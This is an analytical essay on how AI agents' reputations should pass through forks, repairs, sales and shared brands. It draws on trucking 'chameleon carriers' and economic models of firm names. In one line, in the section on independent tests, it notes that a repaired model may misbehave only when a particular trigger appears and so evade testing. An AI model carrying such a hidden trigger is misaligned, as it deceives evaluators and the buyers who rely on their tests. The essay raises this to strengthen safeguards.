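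Chameleon carriers are still on the roads. In February 2026, a truck crash killed four people in Indiana. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers*, from Harriet Hageman's office, reports that the truck belonged to a network operating under several identities, with 91 crashes between them. Her bill, and a Senate version introduced in July, would have FMCSA study how common such companies are and build a tool to detect them at registration. The Senate bill would also require an audit of the tool after two years, which would count its errors as well as the applications it flagged, according to FreightWaves' *New Senate bill targets ‘chameleon carriers’ that reopen to escape penalties*. In November, Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* that the targets included reincarnated companies, falsified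 inspections and fraudulent registrations. Even counting all these kinds together, 20 cases are few for an industry with hundreds of thousands of companies.

### Four rules for AI agents

A platform could pass on an agent's whole record, give the old record less weight, pass on only the bad marks, or allow a fresh start once someone verifies that the agent has changed. The choice affects operators who fork an agent to escape its record, operators who honestly repair a fault, and newcomers who use the same model.

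| Rule | Forking to escape a record | Honest repair | New users of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | No escape, but each fork also gets the good marks | Old failures count long after the repair | They start with other people's results |
| Discounted inheritance | Each fork sheds part of the bad record | Recovery is faster | They carry a smaller burden |
| Bad marks only | No escape, and no good marks to copy | The repaired agent starts below the old one | They carry the heaviest burden |
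| Fresh start after a verified change | Escape only by passing the check | Recovery is fastest | They benefit if they use the repaired version |

Suppose an agent has 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, and buyers pay more for agents with a score of at least 95%. An agent that starts with *a* good and *b* bad outcomes reaches 95% after *g* more good ones if

(a + g) / (a + b + g) ≥ 0.95, which means g ≥ 19b − a

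At half weight, a successor inherits 45 good outcomes and 5 bad ones, so it needs 19 × 5 − 45 = 50 good outcomes in a row. The last column of the table adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to every record, a common way to stop a newcomer from getting a perfect score after one deal.

| Rule | Starting record | Starting score | Good outcomes needed | Needed with the imaginary outcomes |
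|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | 90 good, 10 bad | 90% | 100 | 118 |
| Half weight | 45 good, 5 bad | 90% | 50 | 68 |
| Bad marks only | 0 good, 10 bad | 0% | 190 | 208 |
| Blank newcomer | None | None | 1 | 18 |

The half-weight successor starts with the same score as its parent but recovers twice as fast. If the platform halves the record again at every fork, then after four forks in a row the agent needs only 7 good outcomes to recover. The platform can prevent this by calculating the discount from the original record and granting it only once.

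### When does forking pay?

Let V(R) be the value of the future business that an operator expects under a record R, and let c be the cost of creating a fork and registering it. If the parent has record R and the fork inherits record I, the operator gains nothing by moving its business to the fork as long as

V(I) − c ≤ V(R)

When forking costs almost nothing, this condition becomes V(I) ≤ V(R), so a fork must not start better placed than its parent. The comparison has to include how fast each record can recover, because two records with the same displayed score may recover at different speeds. Suppose each deal earns 10 once the agent's score reaches 95%, and 5 before that. Ignoring interest, a parent that needs 100 deals to reach 95% gives up 500, while a fork that inherits the record at half weight needs only 50 deals and gives up 250. Forking is therefore profitable unless it costs at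 least 250. An agent already above 95% gains nothing from the half weighting, so the agents that use it will mostly be those with bad records to escape.

Full inheritance and passing on only the bad marks both meet the condition, but an operator can get around either rule by keeping a fork in reserve. The fork inherits the parent's clean record, and thefts that the parent commits after the split don't count against the fork. Preventing this requires bad marks to keep passing between forks for as long as the same principal controls them, much as FMCSA can merge the records of affiliated companies.

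Good marks need different treatment from bad ones. If 100 forks each inherit 90 good outcomes, the operator has 9,000 good marks from 90 satisfied customers, and buyers may trust each fork with as much money as they would the original. The forks could instead share one good record and one limit on the total money at risk.

### Repairing a fault and changing a motive

Discounting an inherited record makes more sense for faults than for thefts. Suppose the ten bad outcomes came from a fault that made the agent misread invoices, and the developer fixes it, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1%. If the repaired agent inherits the full record, it needs about 125 deals, on average, to raise its score to 95%. It needs about 63 if the record counts at half weight, and about 238 if it inherits only the bad marks. If the developer only claims to have fixed the fault, the agent will keep failing in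 about 10% of its deals. Its score will then tend to stay near 90% with either full or half-weight inheritance, so a discount won't make an incompetent agent look good for long.

An operator that chose to steal can easily behave well for 50 deals and then steal again, and replacing the model doesn't change the operator's motives. Thefts should therefore stay on the operator's record at full weight, while the platform can discount software failures after a repair. Operators would have a reason to blame every theft on the software, so the platform could hold them responsible for a loss until the evidence shows otherwise.

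Independent tests could replace some of the deals that a repaired agent must complete to prove itself. If the agent completes 59 randomly chosen test jobs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of such jobs. The jobs should include the kind that went wrong, and the operator mustn't know them beforehand. The tests can still miss a model that misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, so temporarily limiting how much money the agent can handle makes a fresh start safer.

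### People who share a model

When a developer releases a model to thousands of operators, the model's record can help buyers predict how a new operator's agent will perform. But passing the full record to every operator would punish most of them for mistakes they didn't make.

A newcomer could instead inherit the model's record at a low weight. At one-tenth weight, the record in the example becomes 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one, and the newcomer needs 10 good outcomes of its own to reach 95%. Its own results would soon outweigh the inherited ones. Operators would still have some reason to choose a reliable model, and developers would have some reason to repair a faulty one. Operators' choices would be affected less where most agents use the same few models, because nearly all agents would inherit similar records.

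Inheritance also increases the damage from false complaints. On an open registry, an attacker could easily harm every descendant of a popular agent by filing false complaints against the original. A platform should therefore verify a bad mark before passing it on, even if it displays unverified ones on the original agent's page.

### Hidden descent and hidden updates

Every inheritance rule depends on knowing which agent came from which. Tests of weights and behaviour can provide evidence of descent, but an operator with a bad record will try to hide the connection and register its agent as a newcomer with no record. Harsher rules give it more reason to do so. In the example, if only bad marks pass on, an operator that admits the connection needs 190 good outcomes, while one that hides it needs 1. Even an operator that has repaired its agent might prefer to hide the agent's origin.

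The rules can also discourage operators from announcing updates. If every new version loses half its record, an operator with an excellent record has reason to hide a real update, while one with a poor record has reason to announce trivial ones. Frequent updates make this worse, because with two a year, an outcome from three years ago would count for only 1/64 of its original weight. Keeping the full record by default, with the date of each update marked, would avoid rewarding either practice and let buyers see whether results had changed.

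Some buyers may still avoid an agent that has just been updated, so the platform may also need to penalize operators who hide updates. If announcing an update costs an operator 50 in lost business and the platform detects a third of hidden updates, the penalty has to exceed 150 to make disclosure cheaper on average. US trucking law similarly requires applicants to disclose common ownership, control and family ties with other carriers, and Benesch notes that FMCSA may suspend or revoke the registration of those that don't.

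In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang and colleagues propose a technical basis for such rules. They link the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain, so that others can check all three. They also keep separate reputations for different subjects. This would suit model updates, because a new version may be better at programming but worse at handling payments, and applying the same discount to its old record in each would be wrong for both. They have measured the overhead of the identity checks in a prototype and simulated attacks by colluding agents that disguise themselves across subjects, but leave the right threshold for punishment to future work. Proving that the code has changed also doesn't determine how much of the old record should still count.

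Someone must also have the authority to apply the rule. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company or a shared marketplace can require operators to declare where an agent came from and can merge records, as FMCSA does. On an open registry, each buyer or scoring service would have to choose its own rule. Operators with bad records could then seek customers who rely on the most lenient rule, much as some movers may have applied as freight companies to avoid FMCSA's checks.

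## Can a firm's name carry the reputation of its AI agents?

Platforms need inheritance rules because an agent's old and new names look unrelated. If a company instead runs all its agents under its own name, each new agent starts with the company's record. The name can outlast the company's current owners, but an owner about to leave needs a reason to protect it.

### A name worth selling

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, argued that the price a firm's name will fetch gives its owner a reason to protect the name's reputation. In his model, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, and both get 0 if the buyer doesn't. If the buyer does, both get 1 if the seller deals honestly, but if the seller abuses the trust, the seller gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. A seller who trades only once will abuse the trust, so no buyer will trust that seller. But a seller who trades forever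 will stay honest if buyers never come back after an abuse and the seller values next period's income at least half as much as today's.

Now suppose each seller buys a name from its previous owner at price p and trades under it for only one period. Buyers trust only names with a clean history. An honest owner earns 1 and sells the name for p, while a dishonest one earns 2 and has nothing to sell, so honesty is more profitable if p is above 1. If owners value next period's income at 95% of today's, they would pay up to 20 for a name that buyers will always trust, so a series of short-lived owners can be as trustworthy as one permanent owner.

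Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, points out that the firm in this theory is just an intangible name, which matters only if the people who make decisions under it have an interest in keeping its reputation good. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Something to Prove*, finds a similar motive in firms where seniors work with juniors. The seniors keep making an effort because they hope to sell their stake to the juniors.

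The price of a firm's name depends on what buyers expect. If they distrust every name, nobody will pay for one and owners have nothing to protect. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, consider it a shortcoming of Kreps's model that it allows this outcome as well as the one in which buyers trust names.

Cheap new names also limit the price of old ones, since nobody will pay more than it costs to establish a new name. In the earlier illustration, a patient newcomer gives up 10 per period for five periods, and would pay about 45 to avoid that. An owner who plans to sell next period therefore has about 43 at stake, the same as an owner who plans to carry on. False reviews that shorten the newcomer's wait also lower the price of an old name, which weakens a departing owner's incentive to stay honest.

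### Selling a name in secret

Kreps's sellers are all alike, but *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) assumes that some are better than others and that clients can't see when a name changes hands. Under these conditions, owners always trade names, but there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. Bad sellers have a strong reason to buy them because, unlike good sellers, they can't build a good record on their own.

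*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) adds effort to the model. As an illustration, suppose half the sellers are good and succeed on 80% of jobs. The rest are opportunists, who choose how much effort to make. Full effort costs them $13.33 and gives them the same 80% chance of success. Half the effort costs $3.33 and gives them a 40% chance. A success is worth $100 to the client, who pays in advance.

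The model has two periods. After the first, the older sellers retire and new ones replace them, while the younger sellers stay. Anyone who fails takes a new name for free, so clients in the second period see only names with a success and names without a history. Opportunists make no effort in the second period because the market is about to end. Clients therefore pay $80 multiplied by the chance that the seller is good. The table is calculated from the model's formulas, assuming good sellers and opportunists are equally likely to buy a name.

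| | Owners can't sell names | Owners can sell names secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a successful name belongs to a good seller | 65% | 58% |
| Payment to a seller with a successful name | $52 | $47 |
| Payment to a seller with a new name | $35 | $30 |
| Price of a successful name | None | $17 |
| Effort by opportunists who will carry on | 53% | 50% |
| Effort by opportunists about to retire | 0% | 50% |

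With half effort, a retiring opportunist has a 40% chance of getting a name worth about $17. That chance is worth $6.67 on average, twice what the effort costs. A younger opportunist gains as much from a success, through higher pay next period, and so makes the same effort. Secret sales make a good name slightly less informative, but they nearly double the average effort of opportunists in the first period.

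If clients in this example could see the sales, they would learn nothing about a new owner from a bought name. They would pay its owner no more than someone with a new name, so the price of the name would fall to zero and retiring opportunists would stop making an effort. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* concludes that making sales public can cause the market for names to collapse. Hiding sales can therefore benefit clients, even though each client would like to know who is behind the name.

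Other economists view the trade in firm names less favourably. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies with poorly informed buyers and found that the trade did not improve the quality sold and could make outcomes worse. Marvel and Ye (2008) found that when firms can sell their trademarks, they receive the full value of their reputation when they sell but smaller rewards for good work before then. Owners who prefer money sooner are worse off, and fewer firms enter the market. Banning the trade increases welfare where entry is expensive.

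### Who pays most for a good name?

Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, consider competent firms, which can choose to make an effort, and inept ones, which can't. Both types compete to take over the reputations of firms that leave the market. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and improve it. Inept firms do better by buying a high reputation and using it up, or by buying a low one.

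Names with average reputations suit competent firms. Suppose competent firms succeed on 80% of jobs and inept ones on 40%. If clients think there is a 50% chance that a firm is competent, one success raises this to 67% and one failure lowers it to 25%. If they start at 95%, a success raises it to 97% and a failure lowers it only to 86%. Competence therefore affects a firm's reputation most when clients are unsure. Under a highly regarded name, a competent firm gains less from good work and an inept firm keeps its good reputation for longer.

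A thief may value a good name even more than an inept firm does. In an earlier example, an agent earned 10 a period in fees and could steal 60 of its clients' money. An honest buyer would pay about 45 for the agent's name to avoid five periods without business. A thief who planned to steal at once and disappear would pay up to 60. So the prospect of a sale may have kept the old owner honest for years, but the sale itself could then hand the clients to a thief.

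A name doesn't always lose its value when customers can see that the business has been sold. Hakenes and Peitz studied doctors' practices in Germany, where patients can see that a new doctor has taken over. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees but are more likely to leave, and one practitioners' guide says about 30% of them switch after a change of owner. Practices with many such patients still sell at a premium.

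In their model, a good doctor will pay more for these patients than a bad one. Patients can tell that a doctor is bad after one treatment, and many of the most profitable patients then leave, while a good doctor keeps them for years. Good new doctors therefore buy the practices of good old ones, and patients are right to stay. This requires that patients learn quickly and that a bad doctor can gain only a limited amount before they leave. For example, if these patients bring in an extra 10 a period, a bad doctor gains about 10 from the purchase, while a good doctor who would otherwise need five periods to attract such patients gains about 45.

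AI agents that write reports or check code may resemble the doctors, because a bad owner earns only a few undeserved fees before clients notice. Agents that hold clients' money are different because a new owner can take it all on the first day. If a platform halved the business a name could handle in the first period after a sale, a thief who stole during that period could take only 30, while an honest buyer would still pay about 40 for the name. However, a thief could avoid this limit by behaving well until it ended.

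### Selling an AI agent with its ratings

An owner can sell an agent registered under ERC-8004 by transferring its token. According to Xiong and colleagues, ratings are tied to the agent's number, so they stay with it when the token changes hands. The transfer clears the payment address so clients don't accidentally pay the old owner. The new owner can then replace the registration file and keep the ratings, even if everything else about the agent changes.

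The blockchain records each of these sales as a transfer, but the contract's summary of an agent's ratings shows only their number and average. Clients whose software checks the transfer history can separate ratings earned before and after a sale, but those who look only at the average cannot tell that a sale took place, like the clients in Tadelis's model.

A transfer doesn't prove that somebody bought a reputation, since platforms such as Nookplot register agents and then transfer them to others. An owner can also sell an agent without a recorded transfer, by selling the company that owns it or handing over control of the wallet.

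*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would add an identity that owners can't transfer. It would link an agent's registrations on several blockchains and combine their ratings. Penalties would remain even if the owner later removed a link, which would make it harder to escape a bad record on another blockchain. The proposal argues that a buyer would otherwise inherit trust it had not earned, and accepts the loss of a resale market. In Tadelis's model, losing that market would remove a retiring owner's reason to keep working well. The ban on transfers would also be incomplete, because TAP supports wallets controlled by several people, and those people can change while the wallet stays the same.

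Clients may care less about a change of owner if the agent itself stays the same. In a discussion of ERC-8004 on an Ethereum forum, one developer objected that an agent may not produce the same results after a sale. A separate Ethereum proposal would let people verify that an agent's encrypted model, memory and character had moved to the new owner along with the token. The agent would then keep its skills, which may be most of what a client of a coding agent cares about, but verifying the transfer wouldn't show whether the new owner planned to steal.

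### One name on many products

A company can use one name for a coding assistant, a shopping agent and a health chatbot, which economists call *umbrella branding*. Hakenes and Peitz review several models of it. In Wernerfelt's model, a firm that puts its established name on a new product risks damaging the old product's reputation if the new one is bad. In Cabral's, a firm's products tend to be similar in quality, so customers have reason to judge one by another.

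Sharing a name can deter cheating that separate names would not. Suppose a company sells five products, and each one's reputation is worth 43 in future income. The company could gain 100 by cheating on one product and 10 by cheating on each of the others. If the products have separate names, it cheats on the first, because 100 is more than 43. If they share a name and customers would leave all five after one scandal, cheating on any of them would lose the company 215 in future income. The most it could gain, by cheating on all five at once, is 140, so it stays honest.

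But sharing a name can also spread dishonesty. If the company could gain 100 by cheating on each of four products and 10 by cheating on the fifth, cheating on all five would bring in 410, more than 215. It would then cheat even on the fifth product, which it would have sold honestly under a separate name.

A firm's name can carry the reputation of its AI agents only if customers treat a failure in one product as a warning about the others. That makes sense if the products use the same model or the same people test them. A company that bought its health chatbot from a supplier could reasonably say that the chatbot's mistakes reveal little about its coding assistant, but they would still reveal something about how carefully the company chooses suppliers.

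### When members rely on everyone else's good conduct

The owner of an umbrella brand bears the whole loss when the brand suffers. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), a group's name depends on separate members, who each bear only part of the loss. Members have no reason to protect the group's reputation if nobody can observe what they do individually, and that reputation doesn't matter if everybody can observe them perfectly, because others then judge each member separately. A collective reputation is useful when others can observe individual members, but only imperfectly.

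In Tirole's example, a car buyer doesn't know which workers built the car and judges it by the brand. A careless worker has little to fear from buyers, but the manufacturer may find out who was careless and dismiss them. A firm can therefore use its brand to discipline workers only if it can see more of what each worker does than its customers can.

Suppose a worker values next period's income at 90% of today's, after allowing for the chance of leaving for other reasons, and a firm detects and dismisses 20% of careless workers each period. Careful work is then worthwhile if the effort costs less than about 64% of the worker's pay. That limit is about 51 in a firm with a good reputation that pays 80, and about 26 in one with a bad reputation that pays 40. If the effort costs 35, both reputations sustain themselves, because only the first firm's job is worth enough to make workers careful.

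In Tirole's model, a bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it. After a period of lax management, workers who have already done bad work have less reason to improve, since the firm may discover that work and dismiss them anyway. New workers suffer from customers' distrust and may become careless too. If the firm replaces workers only as they leave or as it finds evidence against them, it may never recover, and its only chance may be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers.

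An AI company can replace its whole workforce far more cheaply, by withdrawing one model version and running another. This helps after an honest mistake, but it could also make the company less careful beforehand. Business Record's *University Research* reports on theory and experiments in which the chance to reform a company's damaged reputation made cheating more likely. The problem was worse in firms run by their owners than in firms with separate professional managers. If customers forgive a developer as soon as it announces a replacement model, the threat of losing them gives it less reason to test the original.

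### Developers and deployers

At least two names may be attached to an AI agent. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* is the company that uses it to serve customers. The developer's name covers millions of instances and the deployer's perhaps a few hundred. Both names last much longer than an instance created for one task, so both could carry reputations in Kreps's sense.

But an instance doesn't own the name and can't sell it. Kreps's incentive therefore applies to the company's owners, who must control the agents through training, instructions, monitoring and spending limits. Tirole's worker is careful for fear of losing a well-paid job, whereas an instance may not care whether the company ends it. Withdrawing a bad model still protects later customers, because none of its copies will serve them.

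The name that suffers should belong to whoever could have prevented the harm. Customers often can't tell who that was.

| What went wrong | Who could best prevent it | Why the blame may fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a fault | The developer | Customers may know only the deployer |
| The agent had careless instructions or too much authority | The deployer | The model's name may be more famous |
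| A hosting company served a different model | The hosting company | Customers may never have heard of it |
| The operator planned a theft | The operator | It may abandon a little-known name |

When customers blame the deployer for a faulty model, the deployer can pass some of the pressure on to the developer. It uses the model every day, can compare it with others, and may notice a fault that no single customer would. Suppose a fault costs each of 10,000 deployers $50 a year in lost business, or $500,000 in total, and the developer could fix it for $200,000. If each deployer pays the developer $100 a year, the developer recovers the cost of the fix within a year only if it keeps at least 2,000 deployers from leaving. They may not leave anyway if the few alternatives have similar faults or if switching would mean rebuilding their agents. The developer may then decide not to fix the fault,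 even though the fix would save deployers more than it costs.

Blaming the developer for everything has the opposite effect. Suppose an incident does $1 million of damage to the model's reputation, spread evenly over the same 10,000 deployers, so that each loses $100. A deployer that saves $500 by skipping its safety checks gains $400 even if an incident is certain to follow. The deployer needs a reputation of its own to lose, or a developer that monitors its conduct and can cut off its access. Cutting off access is the equivalent of dismissal in Tirole's model, and a deployer that depends on the AI model has good reason to fear it. But the deployer may be able to open another account, so the developer also needs to verify its customers' identities.

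Customers also need to compare failure rates instead of counting incidents. A developer whose model does ten million jobs a day and fails seriously at one in a million will have ten serious failures a day. A rival with a failure rate a hundred times as high but only 10,000 jobs a day will have one. If customers judge by the number of news stories, the developer with the lower failure rate will have the worse reputation.

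A company's name restrains its agents only while the company would lose by giving it up. For a large developer or a bank, the loss would be enormous. A small deployer with a few bad reviews would lose less and could change its name, as the plumbing firms did after complaints. Its agents' records would then disappear with the old name.

### Open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can test the model before release and may lose users if it performs badly, so the developer's name can carry a reputation for the model as published. After release, the developer can't see what most copies do, take them back or stop a dishonest operator from using one. Operators can also fine-tune the model and rename it. If the renamed model causes harm, customers may not know whom to blame, and the developer would have had no way to prevent it.

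Blaming the developer for what every copy does would give it a reason to make the model harder to misuse, or not to release it at all, but would not give operators a reason to behave better. Operators would be like Tirole's unobserved workers, and the developer couldn't dismiss them.

If a known company runs an agent, customers can still judge the agent by the company's reputation. A hosting company can also build a reputation for serving the model it advertises and refusing customers who misuse it. Neither kind of company is involved when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer under a new identifier. An insurer or a marketplace could check that operator's identity and vouch for it, and would then lose business if the agent cheated. Operators would have little reason to pay for this service unless customers were reluctant to deal with agents that nobody vouched for.
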